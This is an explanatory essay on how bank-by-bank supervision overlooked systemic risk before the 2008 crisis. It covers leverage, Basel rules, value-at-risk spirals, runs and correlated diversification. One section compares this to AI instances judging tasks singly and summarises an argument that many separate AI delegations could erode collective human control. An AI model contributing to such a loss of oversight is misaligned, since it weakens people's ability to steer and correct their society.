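# Why individually sound banks missed systemic risk before 2008, and whether AI systems judging one task at a time would miss it too

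## Background: bank safety rules, the 2008 crisis and AI judgment of single tasks

Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, governments tried to keep banking safe mainly by keeping each bank from failing. Supervisors examined each bank's loans, debts and cushion against losses separately, and international rules set a minimum cushion. Economists call this approach microprudential regulation. Supervisors gave much less attention to systemic risk, the risk that large parts of the financial system fail together. After the crisis, governments added macroprudential regulation, which aims to keep the financial system as a whole from failing in ways that harm the economy. A similar problem has since come up with AI systems, which handle requests one at a time. A system that weighs the harm in each request might still contribute to a harm that arises only from all of them together.

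### A bank's balance sheet

Take a bank with assets of 100. Most of these are loans that households and companies must repay, and the rest are bonds, claims on other banks and some cash. To pay for them the bank borrowed 90 from depositors and investors, and its owners supplied the other 10. The owners' 10 is the bank's capital. It is not a pile of money in a vault. It is the part of the funding that nobody can demand back, which is why it absorbs losses first. Leverage is total assets divided by capital, so this bank starts with a leverage of 10. If some borrowers default, the debt of 90 stays where it was and the capital shrinks:

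| Assets | Debt | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 96 | 90 | 6 | 16 |
| 92 | 90 | 2 | 46 |
| 89 | 90 | −1 | insolvent |

Leverage climbs steeply here although the bank has not borrowed another cent.

Owners have a reason to want high leverage in good years. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves central banks, explained in the first chapter of its 2009 annual report, *Rescue, recovery, reform*, that the return on the owners' money equals the return on assets multiplied by the ratio of assets to capital. If the bank above earns 1 on its 100 of assets after paying interest, its owners make 10%. If they had put in only 5 and borrowed 95, the same profit would give them 20%, but a loss of 5, rather than 10, would wipe out their capital.

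How soon the bank must repay its borrowing also matters. Its loans may run for years, while much of the 90 it borrowed may fall due within weeks, so it depends on its lenders to keep renewing. Suppose lenders owed 20 decline to renew, and the bank has to sell loans quickly at 80% of their book value. To raise 20, it must sell loans booked at 25. It loses 5, half of its capital, even though all its borrowers may still be paying on time.

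Banks that trade in markets also estimate how much they could lose when prices move. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank expects a portfolio not to exceed, with a set probability, over a set period. Banks usually estimate it from past prices. If a portfolio has a ten-day VaR of 3 at 99%, there is a 1% chance, according to the bank's model, of losing more than 3 over ten days. VaR does not measure how much more the bank could lose.

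### What the Basel rules required

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wrote the rules on capital. Central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries set up the committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disturbed international markets. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s made members fear that the main international banks were running down their capital just as risks were growing. The committee responded with *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), which became known as Basel I.

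Basel I required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. At least half had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' money and published reserves. Risk-weighting counts a percentage of each asset, usually 0% for the debt of rich-country governments, 20% for most claims on banks, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for loans to companies. Suppose a bank has capital of 10 and assets of 100, with 20 in government bonds, 20 in claims on banks, 40 in mortgages and 20 in company loans. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 4 + 20 + 20 = 44, so it needs capital of 3.52 and passes easily. A bank with 100 in mortgages only would need capital of 4, so its assets could be 25 times its capital. The Basel Committee justified the low weight for mortgages by their very low record of losses in most countries.

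From the start, the Basel Committee's aims included the stability of the international banking system. It also recognized that when banks hold one another's capital, trouble at one spreads quickly to others. Some members wanted a bank's holdings of other banks' capital deducted from its own capital. The Committee decided against a general rule because it thought deduction could impede desirable changes in national banking systems, and it left the choice to each country's supervisor. Each bank's capital ratio was still calculated from its own books.

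An amendment in 1996 let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they needed against market losses. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) prescribed a probability of 99%, a ten-day price shock and at least one year of past data. A bank then had to hold the previous day's VaR or three times the average over the last sixty business days, whichever was higher. Many banks objected to the multiplier of three. The Committee kept it because the models had weaknesses, such as that extreme price moves are more common than the standard bell curve implies and that different markets can suddenly start to rise and fall together. It also noted that a short stretch of data from an unusually calm period could produce a very low measure of risk. The Committee therefore knew the main weaknesses of VaR a decade before the crisis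 and judged that a safety factor would cover them.

Basel II followed in 2004, and countries adopted it at different times. Besides setting minimum capital, it called for supervisors to review each bank's own assessment of how much capital it needed, and for banks to disclose more. It also let banks use their own estimates in the capital formula for loans, if their supervisor approved. The main estimates were the chance that a borrower would default, the amount the borrower would owe at that point, and the share of that amount the bank would lose. For a loan of 100 with a 2% chance of default within a year and a 40% loss on default, the expected loss is 0.02 × 100 × 0.40 = 0.8 a year. Banks were to cover expected losses from interest and provisions, and hold capital against rarer, larger losses. The formula set capital at a level that losses would exceed in one year out of a thousand if the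 model was right.

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) calls that formula "portfolio invariant", meaning that the capital required for a loan depends only on the risk of that loan and not on the bank's other loans. The Committee chose this design because taking account of each bank's actual mix of loans would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. The formula did allow for a bad year that hits all borrowers at once, and supervisors were to deal separately with banks whose lending was too concentrated. But since the capital for a loan did not take account of the lending bank's other loans, it could not take account of what other banks held either.

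Neither accord set a minimum for ready cash or a plain limit on leverage. The Committee added both rules in Basel III, which it agreed in 2010.

### The crisis of 2007 to 2009

American house prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2006, while household mortgage debt rose from 61% to 97% of GDP, according to Weinberg's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*, an essay on the Federal Reserve's history website. Part of the growth came from subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit records or little money to put down, which lenders packaged into securities and sold. The first signs of trouble appeared early in 2007, and New Century, a big subprime lender, went bankrupt that April, according to City AM's *The global financial crisis 10 years on*. In August investors grew wary of asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt secured on pools of loans, and banks became reluctant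 to lend to one another because they no longer knew what their own or other banks' assets were worth. JPMorgan Chase took over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns in the spring of 2008 with the Federal Reserve's help. Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, went bankrupt on 15 September, and the Federal Reserve aided the insurer AIG the next day. By the end of the month the global financial system was on the verge of collapse, according to the BIS. House prices eventually fell by more than a fifth, American output shrank by 4.3% from peak to trough, and unemployment more than doubled, to 10%.

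The BIS recalled in its 2009 report that, before the crisis, supervisors were watching over individual institutions and no one thought the system could collapse. According to the Committee's own history, however, banks entered the crisis with too much leverage and too little cash in reserve. If so, some banks that passed inspection were not sound, and the problem was partly poor inspection of individual banks as well as neglect of the system as a whole.

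### Crockett's distinction

Andrew Crockett, then general manager of the Bank for International Settlements, made the case against relying on bank-by-bank supervision before the crisis, in a September 2000 speech to an international conference of banking supervisors. The speech, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000), distinguished two approaches by their goals and their view of where risk comes from, though both could use the same tools. Microprudential supervision aims to make individual institutions less likely to fail, mainly to protect depositors, and takes market prices and the state of the economy as given. Macroprudential supervision aims to limit the damage financial distress does to the economy, and assumes that banks' collective behavior affects those prices and economic conditions. Crockett deliberately described the two as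 extremes and acknowledged that real supervisors combined elements of both, though he suspected that the microprudential approach still predominated.

He asked his audience to think of the financial system as a portfolio of securities, with each institution as one security. The macroprudential supervisor looks at how the whole portfolio performs, while the microprudential supervisor gives every security equal and separate weight and ignores whether they rise and fall together. Suppose two banks each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. Both will fail in the same year once in ten thousand years if their troubles are unrelated, but once in a hundred years if they own exactly the same loans and borrow in the same way. An inspector who assesses each bank separately will find a 1% chance of failure in either case.

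Crockett disputed the view that "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound." He thought it asked for too much, because a healthy system can withstand occasional failures and protecting every bank weakens market discipline. He also thought this approach might not keep the system stable. He conceded that the statement is trivially true in the sense that a system has no bank failures if no bank ever fails, but he saw a problem in how supervisors try to keep each bank sound. It makes sense for one bank to tighten its lending in a recession, but if all banks do so, the economy weakens further and each bank's existing loans get worse. Similarly, selling into a falling market can push prices down further and prompt more selling. Inferring that the system is safe because each bank is prudent is a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true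 of every part is true of the whole.

Crockett also claimed that costly crises arise more often from exposures that banks share than from the knock-on effects of one bank's failure. He based this on his reading of past crises but gave no count of them, so in 2000 his listeners could reasonably have treated it as a hypothesis.

The word "macroprudential" was then about twenty years old. Clement (2010), in *The term "macroprudential"*, traces it to the late 1970s and to worries about the rapid growth of bank lending to developing countries. In June 1979 W. P. Cooke of the Bank of England, who chaired the Basel Committee, spoke of the point at which "micro-prudential problems became what could be called macro-prudential ones." A Bank of England paper that October gave the example that the growth of each bank's lending might look sustainable when the growth of total lending was not. A draft of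 a public statement by the Group of Ten governors used the word in April 1980, but the final version left it out because some felt it might imply that supervisors had done inadequate work. The word appeared in a public document in 1986 and remained a specialists' term until the crisis.

Claudio Borio, an economist at the BIS, warned in *Implementing a macroprudential framework* (2010) against reducing macroprudential regulation to supervising the very largest banks. Many small banks with similar exposures can matter a great deal as a group even if each is unimportant on its own. Borio pointed out that the turmoil in the American banking crisis of the Great Depression did not start with the largest institutions.

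### AI systems and single tasks

In the AI case, the single task corresponds to the single bank. A model is one trained AI system, and an instance is one running copy of it, working on one task. Many instances of the same model can run at once for different users. Suppose an insurance company asks an instance to write software that will settle claims without clerks. The instance decides whether and how to help based on the request, any files that come with it and what the model learned in training. That decision is a per-task judgment. An instance may well recognise a request to cheat policyholders and refuse it. But it is much harder to infer from one request to automate clerks' work what the combined effect of thousands of similar requests from insurers, courts and ministries will be.

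The combined effect might threaten collective human control, which is people's shared ability to steer their society and correct its course through work, markets, votes and institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this control by handing over work and decisions to AI in many separate steps, without any AI seizing power. Societies now serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought, so on this argument people would lose influence as societies came to depend on them less.

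Kulveit and colleagues also reject a claim much like the one Crockett disputed. They write that methods for making each AI system do what its designers intend are not sufficient to prevent a loss of collective human control. Their argument concerns a possible future, whereas the banking crisis left a record to examine. That record can help answer two questions. Would an AI system that judges every task sensibly miss such a loss of control, as supervisors who examined every bank missed systemic risk? If so, does someone need to monitor the combined effect of the tasks, or could better judgment within each task be enough?

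## How a prudent step by each bank can endanger all of them

Crockett warned in 2000 that banks protecting themselves could weaken one another, but he only sketched how, and economists have since worked out the steps. A bank in trouble can hurt other banks by calling in the money it has lent them. It can also hurt banks it has never dealt with by selling assets that they also own, which lowers the price of those assets.

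### One bank's caution and another bank's run

The simplest case needs only two banks. In *Financial Regulation in a System Context*, Morris and Shin (2008) describe a Bank 2 that has lent to Bank 1 and to other borrowers. Some of the other borrowers default. Bank 1 is as creditworthy as before, but Bank 2 now has less capital, so the prudent course for Bank 2 is to cut its lending, including its lending to Bank 1, to what its remaining capital can support.

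Suppose each bank has assets of 100 and capital of 10, and Bank 2 wants to keep its leverage at 10. A loss of 2 leaves Bank 2 with assets of 98 and capital of 8. At a leverage of 10, that capital supports assets of only 80, so Bank 2 declines to renew 18 of short-term loans to Bank 1, which brings its leverage back to 10. Bank 1 must now repay 18. If nobody else will lend to it, and it can sell its own loans only at 80% of book value, it has to sell loans booked at 22.5 and loses 4.5, more than twice Bank 2's original loss. Bank 1's capital drops from 10 to 5.5 and its leverage rises to about 14, although none of its own borrowers has missed a payment.

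*Reflections on Northern Rock* (Shin, 2009) explains that this happens only when the cut in lending is large, Bank 1 has nowhere else to borrow, and its assets are hard to sell except at a steep discount. In ordinary times, Bank 1 would borrow from someone else at about the same price. The danger therefore arises in bad times, which is also when a bank in Bank 2's position is most likely to have losses.

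Morris and Shin's first proposition is that making one institution sounder may make the whole system less stable. Vincent Reinhart, an economist who commented on the paper when it appeared, thought it would have been clearer to call this "a simple fallacy of composition", an idea as old as macroeconomics. He was right that the idea is old, but their example goes further, because Bank 2 becomes safer by making Bank 1 less safe.

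### A selling spiral

Banks that have never lent to one another can do similar damage through market prices. Take again a bank with assets of 100 and capital of 10 that keeps its leverage at 10, and suppose its assets are securities it can sell. When their price falls by 1%, the bank sells enough to bring its leverage back to 10 and uses the money to repay debt. The table follows the bank through three rounds, assuming that many similar banks sell at the same time and that each round of selling lowers the price by another 1%.

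| Step | Assets | Debt | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Price falls 1% | 99 | 90 | 9 | 11 |
| Bank sells 9 | 90 | 81 | 9 | 10 |
| Price falls 1% | 89.1 | 81 | 8.1 | 11 |
| Bank sells 8.1 | 81 | 72.9 | 8.1 | 10 |
| Price falls 1% | 80.19 | 72.9 | 7.29 | 11 |
| Bank sells 7.29 | 72.9 | 65.61 | 7.29 | 10 |

If only one bank sold, the price would hardly move and the sequence would end at the third row of the table. The bank would be safer for having sold, since it would lose 10% of its capital in another 1% fall rather than 11%. But when all the banks sell, their selling turns an initial 1% fall, which came from outside the banks, into a fall of about 3% by the end of the table, and each bank loses 27% of its capital.

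How much a bank has to sell when prices fall depends on its leverage. After a small fall, a bank that wants to restore its old leverage must sell a share of its assets equal to the percentage fall multiplied by one less than its leverage. At a leverage of 10, a 1% fall means selling 9% of its assets. At a leverage of 30, roughly that of the big American investment banks in 2007, it means selling 29%.

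The spiral's strength also depends on who is willing to buy. If buyers with cash limit the price drop after the first round of sales to 0.2%, each bank has to sell 1.62 next instead of 8.1, and the spiral soon dies out. If the price drops by 2%, each bank has to sell 16.2, more than in the first round. In the example, a bank could also avoid selling 9 of assets after the first price fall by raising 0.9 of new capital. But investors are reluctant to put money into banks when markets are in distress, and Morris and Shin report that banks typically sell.

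In the Geneva Report, *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation*, Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues (2009) based their case for reform on this kind of spiral. They repeated Crockett's objection from 2000 and called it a fallacy of composition to assume that making each bank safe makes the system safe. They also argued that new and complicated securities could not be the basic cause of the crisis that began in 2007, because it was closer to the hundredth banking crisis than the first.

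The original losses were also small enough to suggest that something amplified them. In the World Economic Forum's *How can we control systemic risk?* (2015), Jon Danielsson and Jean-Pierre Zigrand repeat an estimate that losses on American subprime mortgages were about as large as those from a 2% fall in share prices, which often happens in a day without any crisis. However, the comparison does not measure how much the selling added, because many shareholders have not borrowed to buy their shares.

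### Value at risk and endogenous risk

The bank in the table kept its leverage at a fixed 10. Banks that trade in markets often limit their VaR instead, which can force them to sell even more. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, examine banks that must keep their VaR no higher than their capital. The highest leverage such a bank can have is 1 divided by its VaR per dollar of assets:

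assets ÷ capital = 1 ÷ VaR

With a VaR of 10% of assets, a bank with capital of 10 can hold assets of 100. After a 1% price fall, it has assets of 99 and capital of 9. But the bank estimates VaR from past prices, which now include the fall. If the estimate rises from 10% to 11%, capital of 9 supports assets of only 81.8. The bank then has to sell 17.2 of assets, almost twice as much as the bank with fixed leverage. Heavier selling makes prices more volatile, which raises the estimate again.

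In quiet years the process runs in reverse. If the estimate drops to 5%, the same capital supports twice the assets. Banks borrow to buy more securities, prices rise steadily, and the securities look even safer. The multiplier of three in the 1996 Basel rules did not break this loop, because it required more capital at every level of VaR but kept the requirement proportional to VaR. Averaging VaR over sixty days slowed the changes in the requirement.

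Danielsson and his co-authors use the term "endogenous risk" for the volatility that market participants add by reacting to events and to one another. They compare it to the swaying of the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge in London. A gust of wind moves the bridge slightly, and the people crossing it shift their weight to keep their balance. Because they all shift at once, they push the bridge further and have to shift again, so it can keep swaying long after the wind has dropped.

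To isolate the effect of a VaR limit, the researchers modeled a market with two groups of investors. In the model, financial institutions care only about expected profit, not risk, but must keep their VaR within their capital. Value investors buy more as the price falls. With the parameters the researchers chose, the risky security has an annual volatility of 40% when there are no institutions. Well-capitalized institutions bring volatility below 40% because they buy when others sell. As their capital runs down, volatility climbs far above 40%, and a lower price makes them sell rather than buy. When the researchers simulated prices with and without the institutions, using the same sequence of outside news, prices rose further and then crashed harder with the institutions.

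The model includes neither panic nor risk aversion, so it shows that the VaR limit alone can produce a spiral. But the researchers roughly calibrated its parameters instead of estimating them from data, so it cannot be used to measure how much of the 2008 crash came from VaR limits.

Daníelsson and Shin had raised the problem well before the crisis. When the Basel Committee asked for comments on its plans for Basel II, Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) replied in *An Academic Response to Basel II*. They objected that banks' models treated market risk like the weather, which forecasts cannot change. But when banks' models forecast volatile prices, the banks sell, and their selling makes prices volatile. On ordinary days this hardly matters, because traders have different aims and attitudes to risk, so their trades roughly cancel out. In a crisis, banks with similar models all sell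 at once.

The response predicted that VaR rules could cause crashes that would not otherwise happen. The rules would encourage banks to use similar models and would stop bolder investors from buying what cautious banks had to sell. The economists also expected banks to lend too much in booms and too little in recessions. They feared the proposals as a whole would make the financial system more prone to crises, and urged the Committee to "reconsider before it is too late."

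As evidence, they cited October 1998, when the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days as investors who had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets tried to sell them at the same time. They also cited the stock market crash of 1987, when many institutions were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that requires selling as prices fall. Both episodes fit the general mechanism, but neither tests the effect of bank capital rules, for which they relied on simulations.

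The crisis six years later resembled their warning, but this does not mean Basel II caused it. Countries were still adopting the new rules when it began, and Morris and Shin thought Basel II played little part in it. Banks had already been using VaR for years, both under the 1996 rules and for their own purposes.

The 2001 response also questioned the popular remedy of publishing more information about banks' positions. A regulator who knows banks' combined holdings can set better capital requirements or supply cash early in a crisis. If the regulator publishes the total, every bank acts on the same information. That could prevent some crises, but it could make others worse by leading banks to behave more alike.

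### Why lenders leave together

Lenders to a bank also have to guess what other lenders will do. Morris and Shin analyze this with a thought experiment that the economist Lawrence Summers presented in a 2000 lecture. Each investor has put $10 into a borrower's business. Investors who stay earn $1 if the borrower remains solvent and lose their $10 if it goes bankrupt. Anyone who withdraws now neither gains nor loses. The borrower can survive if no more than a third of the investors withdraw.

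Each investor should do what they expect the others to do, so they could all stay or all leave. Summers thought the good outcome, in which they all stay, was much more robust, but Morris and Shin calculated that the investors would leave.

An investor has $10 to lose and $1 to gain, so staying makes sense only if the borrower's chance of survival is above 10/11, or about 91%. Morris and Shin estimated that chance using global games, in which each investor has slightly imprecise information about the borrower and can't be sure what the others will do. In the simplest version, a wavering investor treats every share of investors staying, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance that at least two-thirds will stay, as survival requires, is then one in three, far below 91%. The investor therefore withdraws, and so do others who reason the same way.

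More generally, let *k* be the share of investors who must stay for the borrower to survive, and let *c* be what an investor loses by staying too long, divided by the payoff if all goes well. In Summers's example, *k* is 2/3 and *c* is $10 divided by $11. In the simplest version, investors stay if *k* + *c* is less than 1. Here the sum is about 1.58, so they leave. With the same *k*, they would stay only if they stood to lose less than 50 cents for each dollar they could gain.

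A borrower can lower *k* by holding more cash, because it can then pay more of the investors who leave. If the investors are themselves banks, they can lower *c* by holding more cash of their own, because a loss is then less likely to start a run on them. A supervisor who checks only the borrower's cash will therefore miss part of what determines whether there is a run.

### Northern Rock and Bear Stearns

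Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, made almost no subprime loans. Its assets grew from £17.4 billion in June 1998 to £113.5 billion in June 2007, much faster than its deposits. By then ordinary savers supplied only 23% of its funding, and it raised most of the rest in financial markets. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas closed three funds that had invested in American subprime mortgages, and short-term lending between financial institutions nearly stopped. Northern Rock told its regulator about its funding problems within days.

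Savers queued outside Northern Rock's branches after the Bank of England had announced emergency support. According to Shin, professional lenders had already done the damage by declining to renew their loans. The bank's short- and medium-term market borrowing fell from £26.7 billion in June to £11.5 billion in December. Savers withdrew nearly as much, about £14 billion net. These half-yearly figures do not show who left first, but Northern Rock warned its regulator a month before the queues formed.

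Short-term credit dried up across the whole market, not just for Northern Rock, so Shin doubts that the lenders left mainly because they feared one another's withdrawals. As risk rose, their own rules and regulations required them to lend less, much like Bank 2 in the two-bank example. The Geneva Report says Northern Rock might have survived with the same assets if it had borrowed for longer terms. But its assets were 58 times its common equity, so losing less than 2% of their value would have wiped out that equity.

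Bear Stearns had a different kind of business but also depended on short-term borrowing. At the end of November 2007, the investment bank had $395 billion in assets and equity equal to about 3% of that. It held about $20 billion in cash, or 5% of its assets. About $87 billion, or 22% of its funding, was mostly money that hedge funds and other customers could withdraw. From 10 to 13 March 2008, its cash fell from $18 billion to $2 billion. JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it that weekend.

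Christopher Cox, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote a week later that Bear Stearns had met its capital requirements throughout and had failed for lack of confidence, "not a lack of capital." His agency supervised Bear Stearns, so he had a reason to defend the numbers. He added that the rules had fully protected the firm's customers. Morris and Shin replied that the run had helped to protect those who withdrew but had brought down Bear Stearns.

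Some of Bear Stearns's most important lenders were money market funds, which had especially strong reasons to stop lending. They lent through repos, short-term loans in which the borrower sells securities and agrees to buy them back at a set price. Most of these funds could not hold the kind of hard-to-sell securities that Bear Stearns had pledged. If it had defaulted, they would have had to sell the securities at once, perhaps at a large loss, and their own investors might have run, so their *c* was very high.

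Repo lenders also lend less than the securities are worth, and the difference is called the haircut. With a haircut of 2%, a borrower needs $2 of its own money to hold $100 of securities, so its leverage can reach 50. If the haircut rises to 4%, the limit falls to 25, and a borrower at the old limit must double its capital or sell half its assets. Shin reports that the haircut on top-rated mortgage securities was typically 2% but had reached 20% by March 2008, which cut maximum leverage from 50 to 5. Lenders raised haircuts to protect themselves against falling prices, and together these increases forced borrowers to sell.

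### Do runs happen only to weak banks?

Defenders of the Basel rules could answer that lenders ran from Bear Stearns because they doubted its assets, and that a quick sale would have revealed it to be insolvent. On this view, strong banks seldom suffer runs, so better supervision of each bank would be enough. Morris and Shin concede that runs usually hit weak banks, but they argue that whether a weak bank suffers a run also depends on how nervous its lenders are, and that regulation can both strengthen the bank and calm its lenders. A run can be worth preventing even if it is hard to tell whether the bank is insolvent or has only run out of cash.

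Shin also co-wrote the 2001 response, the Geneva Report and the 2013 model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Other economists have since gathered much more evidence, and most of it supports the objection. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, reviewed research including their own study of 5,120 American bank failures between 1863 and 2024. Banks that failed had almost always been weak beforehand, and among national banks before 1935 the weakness was visible on average five years ahead. Before the United States introduced deposit insurance, the assets of failed banks covered on average only 75% of their debts. Runs on solvent banks accounted for between 8% and 22% of failures, depending on how much value the failure itself destroyed. The reviewers also attribute the panics of 2007 and 2008 to the housing collapse rather than to chance.

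The same economists then used language models to search old newspapers for bank runs, including runs that banks survived. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026) reports 3,984 runs on American banks from 1863 to 1934. Strong banks had runs too, especially after bad news about the economy or other banks, but the strongest tenth seldom failed. The weakest tenth had a 59% chance of failing after a run. The economists also identified 53 runs that newspapers blamed on false rumors or confusion, and only 11% of those banks failed. They conclude that runs alone rarely turn a small shock into a large crisis.

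This is good evidence against the idea that panic often destroys healthy banks. It is weaker evidence against the selling spiral, which starts from a real loss and makes it larger. A spiral can make a bank insolvent, so a bank that was insolvent when it failed might have stayed solvent if other banks had not been selling. The review finds that more banks failed at the height of the Great Depression than their earlier weakness would predict, and suggests that contagion and falling asset prices may be the reason.

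Some strong banks survived runs by borrowing from other banks or getting new money from their owners. In 28% of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank temporarily stopped paying out deposits. Bear Stearns could not do this, because a firm that stops repaying its overnight loans is in default. Local associations of banks, called clearinghouses, sometimes lent to members in trouble and checked whether they were solvent. The New York clearinghouse did this effectively in the panic of 1873 but not in later panics, because its members found it hard to act for their common benefit.

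Donald Kohn of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, who also commented on Morris and Shin's paper, thought that protecting each institution adequately would go "a long way" toward making the system resilient. The arithmetic of the spiral supports his view, provided the protection is in place before prices fall. After a 1% fall, a bank that held assets of 100 has to sell only 4 to restore a leverage of 5, compared with 9 to restore a leverage of 10. Building up capital in good years also helps other banks, whereas selling assets to restore leverage in a falling market hurts them. But a supervisor examining one bank cannot work out from its books how far prices will fall in a crisis, because that depends on how much other banks have to sell and who is left to buy.

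## How shared exposures escape each bank's own risk measures

Banks can fail together without reacting to one another. Even if no bank calls in a loan or sells into a falling market, a fall in the value of assets they all own hurts them all at once. This danger is harder to notice than a selling spiral because the steps that make banks more alike can also make each one look safer.

### Two banks and two assets

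Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, worked this out for two banks. Suppose there are two assets, farm loans and shipping loans. Over a year, each loses a share of its value equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the other. Real losses are much smaller, but these numbers keep the arithmetic simple. A bank fails if it loses more than 0.9 of its money.

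If one bank holds only farm loans and the other only shipping loans, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

Now suppose both banks split their money equally between the two assets. Each bank's loss is then the average of the two losses, so it fails only if they add up to more than 1.8. If each possible pair of losses is a point in a square with sides of 1, the pairs that add up to more than 1.8 fill a triangle in one corner, with two sides of 0.2 and an area of 0.02. Each bank therefore fails with a probability of 2%. But the banks now own the same assets, so they always fail together, and the probability that both fail is also 2%. A supervisor examining either bank would see its probability of failure fall from 10% to 2%, but not that the probability of both failing had risen from 1% to 2%.

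The extra joint failures happen in years when one asset does terribly and the other almost as badly. If farm loans lose 0.95 and shipping loans lose 0.87, only the farm bank would fail if each bank specialized in one type of loan. If both banks diversified, each would lose 0.91 and both would fail.

*How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) derives formulas that also cover the cases in between. The table applies them to banks that each put most of their money in a different asset.

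| Main asset / other asset | A given bank fails | Exactly one bank fails | Both banks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| 75 / 25 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 55 / 45 | 2.02% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 50 / 50 | 2% | 0% | 2% |

In this example, diversification cuts the chance that at least one bank fails from 19% to 2%. The equal split is worse than full specialization only if losing both banks costs more than 18 times as much as losing one. It could, because a surviving bank can take over a failed one's business, as JPMorgan did with Bear Stearns, but nobody can if both have failed. We can't work out the true ratio from this example. Crockett cited estimates by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that the direct costs of banking crises had exceeded 10% of GDP in more than a dozen cases over fifteen years.

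The argument against a fully equal split requires only that a joint failure cost more than two separate ones. Moving from 50/50 to 55/45 hardly changes each bank's own risk but cuts the chance of a joint failure by about a tenth, so some difference between the banks is worth having. Wagner concluded that full diversification is no longer desirable once systemic crises have extra costs, and that the best degree of diversification may be very low.

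Cadenas and colleagues accept that calculation but point out that banks and regulators commonly judge risk by VaR, which gives no reason to discourage diversification here. In the example, a bank's 99% VaR falls from 0.99 of its money to 0.93 when it splits its holdings equally. The VaR of the two banks combined stays the same, because their total loss is always the loss on farm loans plus the loss on shipping loans, however they divide the loans between them. This is a good reason to distrust VaR as a measure of systemic risk, since a regulator who relied on it would have no objection to a change that doubled the chance of losing both banks.

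Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, studied the conflict between the assets that individual banks want to hold and the distribution of assets that makes multiple failures less likely. In their models, the expected cost of multiple failures depended largely on how much risk the banks took and how much their holdings differed. They suggested that regulators might encourage banks to diversify in different ways.

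Suppose there are four unrelated assets of the same kind instead of two. If each bank splits its money between a different pair, each has a 2% chance of failing, but the chance that both fail is only 0.04%. If both banks spread their money equally over all four, each has about a 0.11% chance of failing, and because they hold the same assets, they fail together. Each bank would prefer the second arrangement, although it makes a joint failure almost three times as likely.

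### Why a larger portfolio does not remove shared risk

The two assets in the example were unrelated, but real loans seldom are. A recession makes farmers and shipping companies more likely to default in the same year. Suppose a bank spreads its money equally over *N* loans. Each loan's loss has a variance of σ², which measures how widely the loss varies around its average, and any two losses have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the bank's average loss is then

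(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The formula can be read as splitting each loan's loss into two parts. One part comes from the borrower's own luck, such as a fire or a lost customer, and has a variance of (1 − ρ)σ². Good and bad luck largely cancel out across borrowers, so this part of the average loss shrinks as *N* grows. The other part comes from something that affects every borrower, such as a recession, and has a variance of ρσ². It is the same for every loan in a given year, so averaging over more loans doesn't reduce it.

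The table shows what happens when σ² is 100 and ρ is 0.2.

| Number of loans | Variance from borrowers' own luck | Variance from the shared cause | Shared part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 10 | 8 | 20 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 20 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 20 | 99.6% |

The last column also gives the correlation between the losses of two banks that each hold that many loans, even if they have no borrower in common. The correlation is 0.2 if each bank has one loan and 0.96 if each has 100. Ordinary diversification removes almost everything that made the banks' results differ. The same arithmetic applies to correlated errors, including those that copies of one AI model make on the same kind of task.

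A careful bank can correctly estimate its exposure to risks it shares with other banks and hold enough capital to survive most bad years, as Basel II required. But a bank that knows it would fail in a once-in-a-thousand-years recession cannot tell from its own loans how many other banks would fail in the same recession.

### How mortgage securities depended on correlation

In the 2000s, banks turned risky mortgages into securities with top ratings, and the ratings depended heavily on estimates of the correlation between defaults. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the method with two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and sells two claims on the pool, called tranches. The junior tranche bears the first loss, so it pays only if both bonds pay. The senior tranche fails to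 pay only if both bonds default.

If the two defaults are unrelated, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of default. If the bonds always default together, it has a 10% chance, the same as each bond. Between these extremes, the probability is 0.01 plus 0.09 times the default correlation, which gives 2.8% at a correlation of 0.2 and 6.4% at 0.6. Someone who examined either bond separately would find a 10% risk in every case.

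Banks could then repeat the process with the junior tranches. A junior tranche has a 19% chance of default, so it is riskier than either bond. But if a bank pools it with the junior tranche from another pair of bonds, it can create a new senior tranche with only a 3.6% chance of default, provided all four bonds default independently. If they always default together, the chance is again 10%.

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a set of tranches on a pool of loans, bonds or other securities. By value, the share of CDOs built from other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006. Many of these CDOs contained tranches of earlier mortgage pools, so they resembled the second round in the example.

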